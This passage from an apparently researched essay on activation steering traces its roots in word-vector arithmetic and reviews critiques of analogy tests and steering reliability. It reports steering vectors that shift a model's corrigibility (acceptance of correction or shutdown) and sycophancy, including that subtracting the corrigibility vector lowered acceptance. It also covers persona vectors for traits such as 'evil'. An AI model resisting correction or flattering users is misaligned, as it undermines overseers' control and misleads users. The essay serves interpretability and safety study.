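The choice of $\theta_h$ mattered a great deal. Li and colleagues scored answers on both truth and informativeness, so that a model couldn't score well by always saying "I have no comment". LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% without steering and 31.2% with a random direction. Steering with the probe's weights raised the score to 34.8%, while the vector from the average false activation to the average true one raised it to 42.3%. So the direction that best separates the two classes was a worse steering vector than the difference of means. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions,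 the difference of means doubled the score from 32.5% to 65.1%. However, in a separate comparison that allowed each method only 5% of the questions, putting worked examples in the prompt gave 49.5% on LLaMA-7B, while steering gave 43.5%.

Zou and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the direction along which their activation differences vary most. For processes such as honesty, they told the model to be honest in one prompt and dishonest in the other, and took the difference between activations on the same output text. They then flipped the sign of every second difference. This helps because principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average. If every pair differs by exactly (0, 1), as in the toy example of man, woman, king and queen, subtracting the average leaves only zeros. After flipping, the differences are (0, 1) and (0, −1), their average is zero,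 and they vary only along the shared axis. The method doesn't determine which end of that axis is "honest", so Zou and colleagues needed a few labelled examples to choose the sign. Bolukbasi and colleagues had built their gender direction in 2016 from the top principal component of ten word-pair differences. Zou and colleagues cite that work in their survey of earlier research, for its evidence of gender bias in text.

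Besides adding a vector $v$ or removing it, they tried a conditional rule:

$$h' = h + \operatorname{sign}(h \cdot v)\,v$$

This pushes each activation further toward whichever side it is already on. They also tried computing a new vector for each input. The model processes the text once with an instruction to be truthful and once with an instruction to be untruthful, and the difference between the two sets of activations becomes the vector. On TruthfulQA, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model chose the right answer 35.9% of the time. A variant of activation addition raised this to 38.8%, the fixed vector to 42.4%, and the input-specific vector to 54.0%, though the last took more than three times as much computation. The size of that last gain is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which each concept has one fixed direction, because the best vector changed with the input.

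Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, simplified the procedure again, and theirs is the version that many later studies build on. They took multiple-choice questions about a behaviour, such as whether the model consents to being changed, and appended either "A" or "B". The two prompts in a pair are therefore identical except for one letter. The steering vector for layer $L$ is the average difference between the activations at that letter:

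$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-) \in D} \big[a_L(p, c_+) - a_L(p, c_-)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the question, $c_+$ is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, $c_-$ is the other letter, and $D$ is a set of questions, often hundreds of them. A single pair would mostly capture the difference between the two letters. Averaging over $D$ removes that difference only if the answer that shows the behaviour is "A" about as often as "B".

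Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger one. They added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown, the larger model's average probability of the matching answer rose from 0.57 to 0.83 when they added the vector and fell to 0.45 when they subtracted it. A system prompt asking for the behaviour gave 0.79 on its own and 0.93 when combined with the vector. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the score fell from 0.63 to 0.60 when they added the vector and to 0.56 when they subtracted it.

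### The procedures side by side

| Work | Source of the contrast | Estimator | Place of use | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mikolov and colleagues, 2013 | One pair of words per question | Single difference | Finished table of word vectors | Nearest word is the right answer |
| Radford and colleagues, 2015 | Three generated faces per term | Mean difference | Input of an image generator | The picture shows the attribute |
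| Kim and colleagues, 2018 | Concept pictures and random pictures | Classifier weights | One layer of an image classifier, left unchanged | Direction in which the class score would move |
| Dathathri and colleagues, 2020 | A classifier or word list for the attribute | Gradient, recomputed for each token | Stored activations of a language model | Attribute and fluency of the text |
| Subramani and colleagues, 2022 | 100 sentences for each sentiment | Optimised sentence vectors, then mean difference | Layer 6 or 7 of 12 | Exact sentence, or changed sentiment |
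| Turner and colleagues, 2023 | One pair of prompts | Single difference | One layer, chosen token positions | Topic, sentiment and toxicity |
| Li and colleagues, 2023 | True and false answers | Mean difference | 48 attention heads, every new token | True and informative answers |
| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Usually 5 to 128 examples | First principal component | Several layers | Classification, then changed answers |
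| Panickssery and colleagues, 2023 | Multiple-choice answers, often hundreds | Mean difference | One layer, every token after the prompt | Probability of the matching answer, ratings by GPT-4 |

The mean difference appears in this table under several names, but it is always the same estimator. The average of the pair differences equals the difference between the two averages:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i^+ - h_i^-) = \bar h^+ - \bar h^-$$

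So once the examples are fixed, the vector is the same however the positive examples are paired with the negative ones. Pairing helps because it makes the two groups match in everything except the intended property. If one group had longer sentences, for example, the vector would also include the difference in length.

Averaging is also the clearest case of researchers learning something twice. Radford and colleagues found in 2015 that single examples gave unstable results and that averaging three made them stable. Turner and colleagues went back to a single pair in 2023. A few months later, Panickssery and colleagues reported that the single-pair method doesn't work consistently across behaviours, and used hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. Starting with a single pair was still reasonable, because it takes very little effort to try.

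I think the technique has two lines of descent, though that may be too tidy. One runs from word offsets through image generators to Turner and colleagues. The other starts with classifiers and gradients and runs through PPLM to Li and colleagues, who connect their mean difference to a technique for normalising image features, not to word analogies. Subramani and colleagues drew on both lines, naming PPLM and earlier work on offset vectors for sentences as models for their own work. This supports the cumulative reading for the idea, but the method was passed down much less smoothly, with people arriving at the same subtraction from different starting points.

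### Steering in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, contrast pairs had become part of the definition of representation engineering. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes the approach as giving a network contrasting pairs of inputs, first to locate a concept and then to control it.

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated the choice of pairs. A user supplies the name and description of a character trait, such as "evil" or "sycophantic", and a language model writes opposing system prompts and test questions. The vector is again a difference between average activations, this time over the model's answers. The researchers also put the vectors to newer uses, monitoring a model's character during conversations, flagging training data likely to shift it, and adding the vector for an unwanted trait during training so that the process would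 push the model less toward that trait.

In 2013, Mikolov and his co-workers also showed that a linear map can carry English word vectors to their Spanish counterparts. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) borrowed this technique in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* to transfer steering vectors between language models. They took the output vectors of 100,000 tokens in a source model and a target model, fitted the matrix $A$ that best maps the first set to the second, and added $\alpha A v$ to the target model, where $v$ is a steering vector from the source and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. They used this to steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with vectors from models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, even though the vectors have different numbers of dimensions. The method relies on the output vectors being arranged similarly in both models. This is true of most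 Llama 3 and GPT-2 models within their own family, but much less so of Gemma 2 models.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, place steering next to ordinary training. Many steps inside a model have the form $Wh + b$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights and $b$ is a fixed vector called the bias. Adding a steering vector $v$ with strength $m$ gives

$$Wh + (b + mv)$$

which only changes the bias. Fine-tuning can change $W$ as well, and LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning, changes $W$ by a matrix of low rank. Li and colleagues had already noticed in 2023 that one could build their intervention permanently into a model's bias terms. On this view, a steering vector is a very small fine-tune that has the same effect on every input. That might explain why the input-specific vectors of Zou and colleagues did better.

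Xu and colleagues also measured how the effects of steering change with its strength. For each prompt they took one answer that shows a concept and one that shows its opposite. They used the ratio of the two answers' probabilities to measure the model's preference for the concept, and the sum to measure utility, the model's likelihood of giving a sensible answer of either kind. With steering vectors, LoRA and fine-tuning, the logarithm of the preference ratio at first rose in a nearly straight line and later levelled off. Utility was highest close to zero strength and fell in both directions. They attribute these patterns to strong steering moving activations out of the region in which the later layers learned to work. They then trained a vector to increase preference while protecting utility, and it did better on both. This brought back optimisation, which activation addition had dropped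 in 2023. Several studies have found steering unreliable from one input or behaviour to the next, as Braun did for contrastive activation addition on 36 datasets.

### Does the same arithmetic occur inside transformers?

In the work described so far, researchers perform the arithmetic on a model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for cases where a model does it without intervention. They gave GPT-2 Medium questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" and converted the activation after each of its 24 layers into a word, as if that layer were the last. The early layers produced nonsense. "Poland" was then the top word for several layers, until "Warsaw" abruptly replaced it at layer 19.

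The switch came from the feed-forward network, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Merullo and colleagues copied the network's output vector from the question about Poland and inserted it while the model was reading a meaningless repeated pattern, "table mug free China". This pushed the model toward "Beijing", whereas a vector that stood only for Warsaw should have pushed it toward "Warsaw". The vector therefore behaved like the capital-city offset of 2013, except that the model had computed it while answering a single question and nobody had built it by subtraction.

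To test how well this worked in general, the researchers replaced the feed-forward outputs in layers 18 to 23 for many countries and words. The right capital rose from roughly 10th to 3rd place on average and reached first place in 21.3% of cases. A vector for capitalising words put the right answer first in 53.5% of cases, and one for the past tense did so in 7.8%. In about 37% of the capital-city cases the vector had no real effect, perhaps because the model had barely learned the capital. On GPT-J, a larger model, the capitalising vector worked well but the other two had weaker effects.

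Merullo and colleagues also found limits that make the comparison with word vectors more convincing. The mechanism appeared only for one-to-one relations, such as country and capital. Gladkova and colleagues had reported in 2016 that word-vector analogies fail on other kinds of relation, such as country and official language. The model also didn't seem to use the mechanism when the prompt already contained the answer. In that case "Warsaw" appeared earlier and without the intermediate "Poland". Removing 24 feed-forward networks from the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM reduced its accuracy by 17% on a task whose answers it could copy from the prompt, and by 73% on a version that required it to change the word first. Overall, this is good evidence that a transformer sometimes adds a reusable relation vector, but weaker evidence that transformers usually recall facts this way, since Merullo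 and colleagues studied the mechanism closely in only one model.

Word-pair offsets can also be tested in the token embeddings that a transformer starts from, the closest thing it has to word2vec's output. In *Mech Interp Puzzle 2*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda averaged the difference between countries and their capitals, using only single-token names, and compared the result with pairs he had left out. The average offset explained 18.58% of the variance in those pairs, compared with 0.25% for a random vector. If we read that share as a squared cosine, a typical pair's offset has a cosine similarity of about 0.43 with the average one. That is far above chance, but more than four fifths of the variation between a country and its capital lies in other directions. Nanda expected the figure for real word2vec to be closer to 100%, but he did not measure it. His result covers only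 the embeddings, not the later layers where steering usually takes place.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested those later layers. They gave Llama-2-7B phrases such as "She travelled to Athens", took the activation at the last token and ran the 2013 analogies on these vectors. On analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing, the raw activations gave the right nearest neighbour 47% of the time. They suspected that other information in the activations, including spelling, capital letters and word length, was interfering. Some attention heads copy a word's meaning from earlier text, and others copy its exact letters. Feucht and colleagues summed the weight matrices of the 80 heads that were best at copying meaning and multiplied each activation by the result before doing the arithmetic, which raised accuracy to 80%. Using the letter-copying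 heads instead worked better for changes of form, as in coding − code + dance = dancing.

These much higher percentages aren't comparable with the 39.6% of 2013, because Feucht and colleagues searched for the nearest neighbour only among the words of the same task, while the earlier program had a vocabulary of 82,000 words. Some relations, such as opposites, can never fit a parallelogram, because an offset that led from "possible" to "impossible" and back again would have to be zero. Other failures are harder to explain. The method did worse on the "-ing" forms of verbs than on capital cities, although the verbs seem simpler, and the wrong answer was often one of the words in the question.

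## Does a correct analogy or a successful steer show a consistent direction?

When Feucht and colleagues ran word analogies on the activations of Llama-2-7B, the wrong answers were often words from the question itself. The 2013 program could not return those words because it excluded them from its search. This exclusion accounts for much of its accuracy, and critics soon found other ways to get an analogy right without a shared offset. Steering results are open to a similar doubt, because a vector can raise a model's average score for a behaviour while having no effect, or the opposite effect, on many individual inputs.

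### Solving analogies without the offset

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, pointed out that the offset rule mixes up two questions: whether the offsets are consistent, and which words happen to lie near the starting word. Take the invented vectors scream (10, 1), screaming (10, 2) and walk (5, 8). The true offset from scream to screaming is (0, 1). Now suppose that the example pair, say debug and debugging, has an unrelated offset of (0.5, −0.3). The rule computes

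$$(10, 1) + (0.5, -0.3) = (10.5, 0.7)$$

This point has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with "scream", 0.991 with "screaming" and 0.585 with "walk". The nearest word is "scream", the word we started from. If the program excludes "scream", it returns "screaming" and the analogy counts as solved, even though the offset it used points away from the true one (cosine similarity −0.51). Subtracting the offset gives (9.5, 1.3), and the program still returns "screaming".

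Linzen measured how often this happens with real word2vec vectors, trained on web pages and Wikipedia. He used the Google test set, which Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues published in 2013 and which has 14 categories of question. When the program could return any word, the nearest one was the starting word in 93% of cases and the second word of the example pair in another 5%.

Linzen then excluded the question's words as answers again and compared the offset rule with cruder rules. One ignored the example pair and returned the nearest neighbour of the starting word. It solved 70% of the plurals, since a noun's plural is often the closest word to it. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it solved 45%. Across all categories, the offset rule was right about 60% of the time and the nearest-neighbour rule about 24%. So the offset does contribute, but a correct plural is hardly evidence for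 it. Superlatives such as "worst" are better evidence because the cruder rules did badly on them.

Linzen also reversed the questions. If adding one offset leads from every city to its state, subtracting that offset should lead back. But accuracy on US cities fell from .69 to .17 in the reversed task. Some drop is expected, because a state has many cities and they can't all differ from it by the same vector. However, accuracy on well-known capitals also fell, from .90 to .53, even though each country has only one. Across categories, changes in the offset rule's accuracy had a correlation of .72 with changes in the nearest-neighbour rule's accuracy, which suggests that the offset rule's success depends a lot on how crowded the area around the starting word is.

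Comparing accuracy with these baselines can reverse the ranking of two sets of vectors. Accuracy on the analogy questions was 53% for vectors trained on a window of two words to each side and 58% for those trained on a window of ten. But the first set exceeded the nearest-neighbour baseline by 42 points and the second by only 33, so the vectors with the lower accuracy gave better evidence of consistent offsets. The rule that excludes the question's words is added to the search by a programmer, so it is not evidence of how the vectors are arranged, though Linzen grants that a person solving analogies would also exclude those words.

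### Analogies as evidence of bias

In *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020) repeated the test with the word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.21 when the program could return the words in the question. Its usual mistake was to repeat the second word, as in "man is to king as woman is to king".

Excluding the question's own words from the possible answers is mostly harmless when the question asks for a plural or a capital, because the right answer is a different word. In questions about bias, the right answer may be one of the excluded words. "Man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" became a standard illustration of prejudice in word vectors, but the code behind it could not return "doctor", which is arguably the unbiased answer. When Nissim and colleagues lifted the restriction, the offset rule returned "doctor". With the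 restriction in place, they got "nurse" only when they used "he" and "she", while "man" and "woman" gave "gynecologist". Similarly, "homemaker", the answer in the title of the 2016 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues, changed to "computer programmer" when the program could repeat a word from the question.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had proposed another formula for finding pairs of nearby words whose difference is parallel to that between, say, "she" and "he". Nissim and colleagues found that its answers depend on settings with no obvious correct value. When they varied the vocabulary size and how close words had to be to count as "nearby", the female counterpart of "doctor" changed between "doctors", "nurse", "midwife" and "gynecologist". With the original settings it was "midwife", because the vocabulary included only the 50,000 most frequent words and "gynecologist" ranked 51,839th.

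In 2019 Manzini and colleagues accidentally ran a reversed control. They meant to ask "black is to criminal as caucasian is to what?" but swapped the two groups. Looking down the list of top answers, they still found one, "police", that seemed to confirm the bias they were looking for. They corrected the query in later versions, but Nissim and colleagues found that some of the new examples also came from well below the top of the list. If a researcher can choose among ten answers, both a question and its opposite may produce something that looks like bias.

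Nissim and colleagues say firmly that word vectors are biased, but they argue that analogies measure that bias badly. Schluter (2018), in *The Word Analogy Testing Caveat*, likewise argued that the usual test gives distorted results even if the regularities exist. Schluter also questioned the popular pictures that flatten word vectors into two dimensions to show neat parallel lines.

### Other scoring rules and harder questions

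Some correct relations fail the test because of how the offset rule adds up its three similarities, to b, to c and (with a minus sign) to a. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, noticed that one large similarity can drown out the other two. They proposed multiplying instead:

$$\frac{\cos(d, b)\,\cos(d, c)}{\cos(d, a) + 0.001}$$

Their example was "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?" With vectors that record how strongly each word is associated with each context, the top two candidates scored as follows.

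| Candidate | Similarity to England | Similarity to London | Similarity to Baghdad | Score by adding | Score by multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Iraq | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

Mosul has the highest sum because it is so similar to Baghdad. Multiplication gives more weight to Iraq's similarity to England, which is about one and a half times Mosul's because Iraq is also a country. On the Google set, multiplying raised accuracy from 62.7% to 66.7% for word2vec vectors and from 45.1% to 68.2% for the association vectors.

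Levy and Goldberg also tested direction alone, choosing the word d for which d − c was most nearly parallel to b − a, however far d was from c. This solved only 14.5% of the Google questions. They suggest that this is because many feminine words lie in roughly the right direction from "king" without being royal. But on another test, which only required ranking a few dozen related pairs, direction alone scored 44.8% and the offset rule 38.5%. So the direction does contain information about the relation, but when the answer can be any word in the vocabulary, much of the offset rule's success depends on closeness to the starting word.

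The choice of questions was a further problem, because more than half of the semantic questions in the Google set are about countries and their capitals. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced a broader set, BATS, with 40 relations, 50 word pairs for each and 99,200 questions. GloVe, a set of word vectors similar to word2vec, got 80.4% of the Google questions right but averaged 28.5% on BATS.

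Accuracy varied widely around this average. Gladkova and colleagues report that vectors made by compressing a table of word associations, with a window of three words, got 77% of capitals and 71% of regular plurals right, but only 28% of countries' languages, 25% of male–female pairs such as actor and actress, and none of the animals' shelters (fox and den) or words ending in "-less". A typical error was to answer "cherry is to red as potato is to what?" with "potatoes". This is Linzen's problem again, except that the neighbour is another form of the barred word, since the program bars "potato" but not "potatoes".

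A wrong answer doesn't prove that the vectors lack the relation, though. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) found that averaging over several word pairs worked better than using a single pair. Estimating whether a candidate belonged to the right class of words helped further, by up to 30% for some vectors and relations. Their result on averaging came seven years before Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds of pairs for steering.

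### How parallel the offsets are

If the analogy test is unreliable in both directions, we need to measure the offsets themselves. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, did this, and first worked out why the starting word usually wins. Let all vectors have length one, and let $o = b - a$ be the offset of the example pair and $o' = d - c$ the true offset from the starting word to the right answer. The right answer beats the starting word when $(c + o) \cdot d > (c + o) \cdot c$, which simplifies to

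$$o \cdot o' > 1 - \cos(c, d)$$

Since $\|o'\|^2 = 2\,(1 - \cos(c, d))$, the condition requires the cosine similarity between the two offsets to be greater than 0.5 if they are equally long. In word2vec vectors, the average similarity between offsets of the same relation is well below that. Even for grammatical endings, the most regular group, it is about 0.3.

Fournier and colleagues argue that a similarity of 0.3 should not be judged against zero, the average similarity of offsets between random words in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Suppose that all the countries lie in one region and all the capitals in another. Then every offset from a country to a capital points in roughly the same direction, including the offsets from France to Beijing and from China to Paris. The offsets would be similar even if the word vectors only distinguished capitals from countries and did not encode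 which capital belongs to which country.

Fournier and colleagues therefore shuffled the pairs within each BATS relation and compared the true offsets with the shuffled ones. Their pairing consistency score is the chance that two randomly chosen true offsets are more parallel than two shuffled ones. A score of 0.5 means the true offsets are no more parallel than the shuffled ones.

| Kind of relation | Average similarity, true pairs | Average similarity, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
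|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical endings (follow, followed) | .295 | .111 | .851 |
| Word formation (able, unable) | .156 | .088 | .679 |
| Facts about the world (Athens, Greece) | .198 | .170 | .559 |
| Dictionary relations (sofa, couch) | .031 | .015 | .539 |

For facts about the world, most of the apparent regularity remains after shuffling. Offsets between completely mismatched categories in that group were even more parallel (.260) than the true ones. Still, the consistency scores are above 0.5 for every group, whereas all the artificial sets scored almost exactly 0.5. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, describe the parallelism as weak but above chance, with offsets closer to perpendicular than to parallel.

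This is the best reply to the critics so far, though most of their criticism still holds. The consistent offsets reported in 2013 were real for grammar but doubtful for many kinds of meaning, and they were much weaker than the accuracy figures implied. The new measure also ranks word vectors differently than accuracy does. ConceptNet Numberbatch, which draws on a hand-built database of facts as well as text, got only 36% of the grammatical analogies right, compared with 69% for word2vec, but its pairing consistency was higher (.924 against .851).

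### Steering one input at a time

Steering experiments have an advantage over the early analogy tests because researchers normally compare the steered model with the same model unsteered. But for some time they reported mainly averages. Tan, Chanin and colleagues looked at individual inputs in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They applied contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, to 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about personality, sycophancy, attitudes to AI risk and similar traits.

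For each question, they took the model's raw score for the answer that shows the trait and subtracted its score for the other answer. They measured this difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope is positive if the vector works as intended and negative if adding it makes the trait less likely.

In Llama-2-7b-Chat, the slope varied widely between questions in every set. Some questions in each set had a negative slope, and in several sets almost half moved in the wrong direction. The average could still be positive because the other questions moved further. For some traits the slopes formed two clusters, which would be odd if the vector represented a single trait that the model applies to all the questions.

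Tan and colleagues traced part of this variation to the answer format. They had balanced the examples so that the answer showing the trait was "A" as often as "B", and "Yes" as often as "No", to keep the vector from simply encoding a letter. This worked, but the effect of steering still depended on the format. In one test of corrigibility, the model was easier to steer when the intended answer was "B", and in a test of self-awareness when it was "A". Presumably the later layers combine the vector with whatever else is in the activation, including which letter goes with which answer, and balancing the examples can't prevent that. In some datasets, the letter and the choice of "Yes" or "No" explained a large part of the variation, while in others most of it remained unexplained.

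They repeated the experiment on Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, which differs from Llama in size, design and training data. Traits that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other (a rank correlation of 0.77). Both models may have learned similar concepts, or flaws in the questions may have affected both in the same way. The correlation alone isn't enough to tell which.

Next, they built a vector under the ordinary prompt and tested it under prompts that told the model to show or suppress the trait. Traits that steered well under the first prompt mostly steered well under the others (0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), though the effect was usually smaller. Vectors also showed a weak tendency to transfer worse when the model's unsteered behaviour differed more between the two prompts. This is inconvenient because people usually want to steer a model toward something it doesn't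 already do.

These transfer tests also matter for the linear representation hypothesis, which, as Tan and colleagues point out, predicts a single direction that works everywhere. Any smooth function looks linear over a small enough region, so success on inputs much like the training examples only shows that the model is linear locally. Tan and colleagues' results fall between local linearity and a direction that works everywhere, and they come from two models and only multiple-choice questions.

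### Agreement among the training examples

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared 36 of these sets and found that the geometry of the training examples predicts how well a trait can be steered. Steering has a larger effect, and fewer inputs move the wrong way, when the differences from individual contrast pairs point in much the same direction as their average. In the six least steerable sets, the differences were scattered, and some were at right angles to the steering vector. Steering also worked better when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering direction.

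Fournier and colleagues had used almost the same statistic for word pairs. If $C$ is the average cosine similarity between the offsets of $N$ pairs, each scaled to length one, then their average similarity to the mean direction is

$$M = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,C}$$

$M$ always overstates how well the offsets agree. With 50 pairs that have no common direction ($C = 0$), $M$ is still 0.14, because each offset is part of the average with which we compare it. For grammatical endings, $C$ is about 0.3 and $M$ about 0.56. The steering paper used 250 training examples, for which $M$ would be only 0.06 without a common direction, so this effect can't explain the high agreement in the most steerable sets. But someone who builds a vector from five or ten pairs should expect a fairly high $M$ from noise alone.

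Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents a trait. In *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, Freenor and Alvarez (2025) propose an alternative for sentence embeddings, which represent each sentence as a single vector. These vectors usually have length one and so lie on a sphere, where the same change of meaning may be a different straight arrow at each starting point. They rotate all the starting points to one place, average the arrows there, and rotate the average back to apply it.

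For negation in seven languages, the sentence vectors that this procedure predicted had an average cosine similarity of 0.788 with the true ones. However, a sentence and its negation share most of their words, so their vectors may be close together to begin with. One way to check, following Linzen's nearest-neighbour rule, is to score the original sentence's vector as the prediction. Freenor and Alvarez compare their method with a plain average difference and with a single rotation for all sentences, but neither of these leaves the original vector unchanged.

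*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) finds that steering one feature also has unwanted effects on others, in proportion to how strongly the features are correlated, and that people's ratings of words show much the same correlations. If so, some side effects reflect the concept as people use it rather than errors in estimating its direction.

### Steering compared with prompting

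In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering works as well as telling the model what to do. For each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, they had a language model write 72 training texts containing the concept. The other 72 training texts were ordinary answers without it. They tested two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on instructions unrelated to the concept. A judge model gave each answer 0 to 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, as when an answer discusses the bridge but ignores the instruction.

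The same methods also had to detect the concept in new texts, where the score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it.

| Method | Detection (chance is 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
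| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

In the word-count row, a classifier that uses only counts of the words in the text, and nothing from inside the model, detects concepts nearly as well as the best directions do. A detection score of 0.94 is therefore only slightly better than what vocabulary alone achieves. Similarly, the plural analogies of 2013 were only slightly harder than finding a nearest neighbour.

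Methods that detect a concept equally well can also differ in how well they steer. The linear probe matches the difference of means at detection but is less than half as good at steering, which agrees with what Li and colleagues saw on TruthfulQA. Prompting did much better on the larger model than on the smaller one, while the difference of means did about equally badly on both.

The concepts may still have a direction. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, also steers by adding a single vector, and it scored more than twice as high as the difference of means, so some of the weakness must come from how researchers estimate the vector. The scoring is also strict, and with every method the model followed instructions less well as the steering strength increased.

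A similar caution applies to sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of directions without labelled examples. Someone then has to label each direction, usually with the help of another language model, and Wu and colleagues warned that poor labels might explain part of the low score. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to select and name the directions, and sparse autoencoders then scored close to LoRA on the same benchmark. The original low score was therefore partly due to the labels, but the improved method needs the supervision that sparse autoencoders were meant to avoid.

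### Random controls for the geometry of hierarchies

Claims about the angles between concept vectors need their own controls. In their work on hierarchies, Park and colleagues predicted that the vector for a broad concept such as "animal" would be at right angles to the step from it to a narrower one, such as mammal − animal. They also predicted that sibling categories would form the corners of a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in more dimensions). Their measurements on a Gemma model seemed to confirm both predictions.

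*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies their code to emotions and to categories of random words. Joy and sadness, which one might expect to point in opposite directions, produced the same right-angled picture as the animals. The random words did too, and they also formed a neat simplex. The post attributes these results to the number of dimensions. The dot product of two random vectors of length one in $n$ dimensions has an average of zero and a variance of $1/n$, so its typical size in this model's 2,048 dimensions is about 0.02.

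Park and colleagues replied in the comments that the plot for joy and sadness had left out their estimate of the vector for joy. With that estimate included, the cosine similarity between sadness and the step from joy to sadness was 0.68, far from a right angle. But they agreed that the original paper lacked baselines, and they had added several. When they replaced the broad concept with a random one, the right angles disappeared, so the number of dimensions alone could not explain them.

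Another of the new baselines worked against them. They shuffled the vectors among the words, so that a "narrow" category might contain dog, sandwich and running, and the "broad" one the same three words plus France, scientist and diamond. The right angles were still there. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that the six word vectors have length one and are all at right angles to each other, and represent each category by its average, $m_3$ or $m_6$. Then

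$$m_6 \cdot m_3 = 3 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{6}, \qquad m_6 \cdot m_6 = 6 \times \tfrac{1}{36} = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

and so $m_6 \cdot (m_3 - m_6) = 0$. The right angle comes from counting the same words twice and has nothing to do with meaning. Park and colleagues then estimated the two vectors from separate sets of words. This time the shuffled categories lost their right angles and the real ones kept them.

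That answers the objection about right angles well, and the control was run because critics asked for it. The reply is weaker on simplices, where it relies mainly on the theory behind them. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a fuller version of the critique, still treats both results as trivial in high-dimensional spaces. The critics also worry about what the geometry means for steering. Joy and sadness have a cosine similarity of 0.22 in Park and colleagues' own figures, so subtracting joy would not amount to adding sadness.

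### Which controls correspond

Several of the checks on word analogies have a counterpart in steering, but some of them test something different there.

| Control | Word analogies | Steering | Same test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No direction | Nearest neighbour of the starting word | The model without the vector | Yes |
| Reversed direction | Subtract the offset | Subtract the vector | No, the expected result differs |
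| Random direction | Offsets between random words | A random vector | Roughly |
| Free choice of answer | Whole vocabulary, including the question's words | Open-ended text instead of "A" or "B" | Roughly |
| Shuffled pairs | France with Beijing, China with Paris | Positive examples with the wrong negative ones | No, the vector stays the same |

In an analogy, the reversed offset should lead to a wrong answer. Linzen found that it still gave the right answer for 45% of plural analogies, which suggests that a correct answer is weak evidence of a consistent direction. In steering, the reversed vector should produce the opposite behaviour, and when it does, that is good evidence that the sign of the direction matters. This doesn't always happen. Panickssery and colleagues' sycophancy vector lowered the score whether it was added or subtracted.

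Outperforming a random direction is an easy test to pass. In Li and colleagues' TruthfulQA experiment, a random direction barely moved the score while the difference of means clearly raised it, which rules out that any disturbance would raise the score. But Fournier and colleagues found no parallelism between fully random pairs and quite a lot between mismatched categories. The steering equivalent of the mismatched categories would be a vector for an unrelated trait, built from questions in the same format. If that vector also changed the answers, the format would be a likely reason.

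Shuffling has no direct equivalent for a steering vector computed as a difference of means, because a vector built from France, China, Paris and Beijing is the same however the capitals and countries are paired. The success of such a vector can therefore show that moving from one group to the other has an effect, but not that the individual pairs share an offset. Testing for a shared offset would require comparing the separate difference vectors before and after a shuffle, as Fournier and colleagues did with words.

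Steering is the better test in the most important respect, which is that a steered activation has to pass through the model's remaining layers before it changes a word. An analogy program looks up the nearest word in a table, so the arrangement of the table can supply the answer. Barring certain answers can affect an analogy result, but it can't produce the effect of a successful steer. That effect is good evidence that the vector influences the model's output, though it doesn't establish that the vector is the only direction for the concept. Braun built vectors for the same traits from seven kinds of prompt, and they performed about equally well even though they pointed in clearly different directions.

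## Does removing a direction remove the concept?

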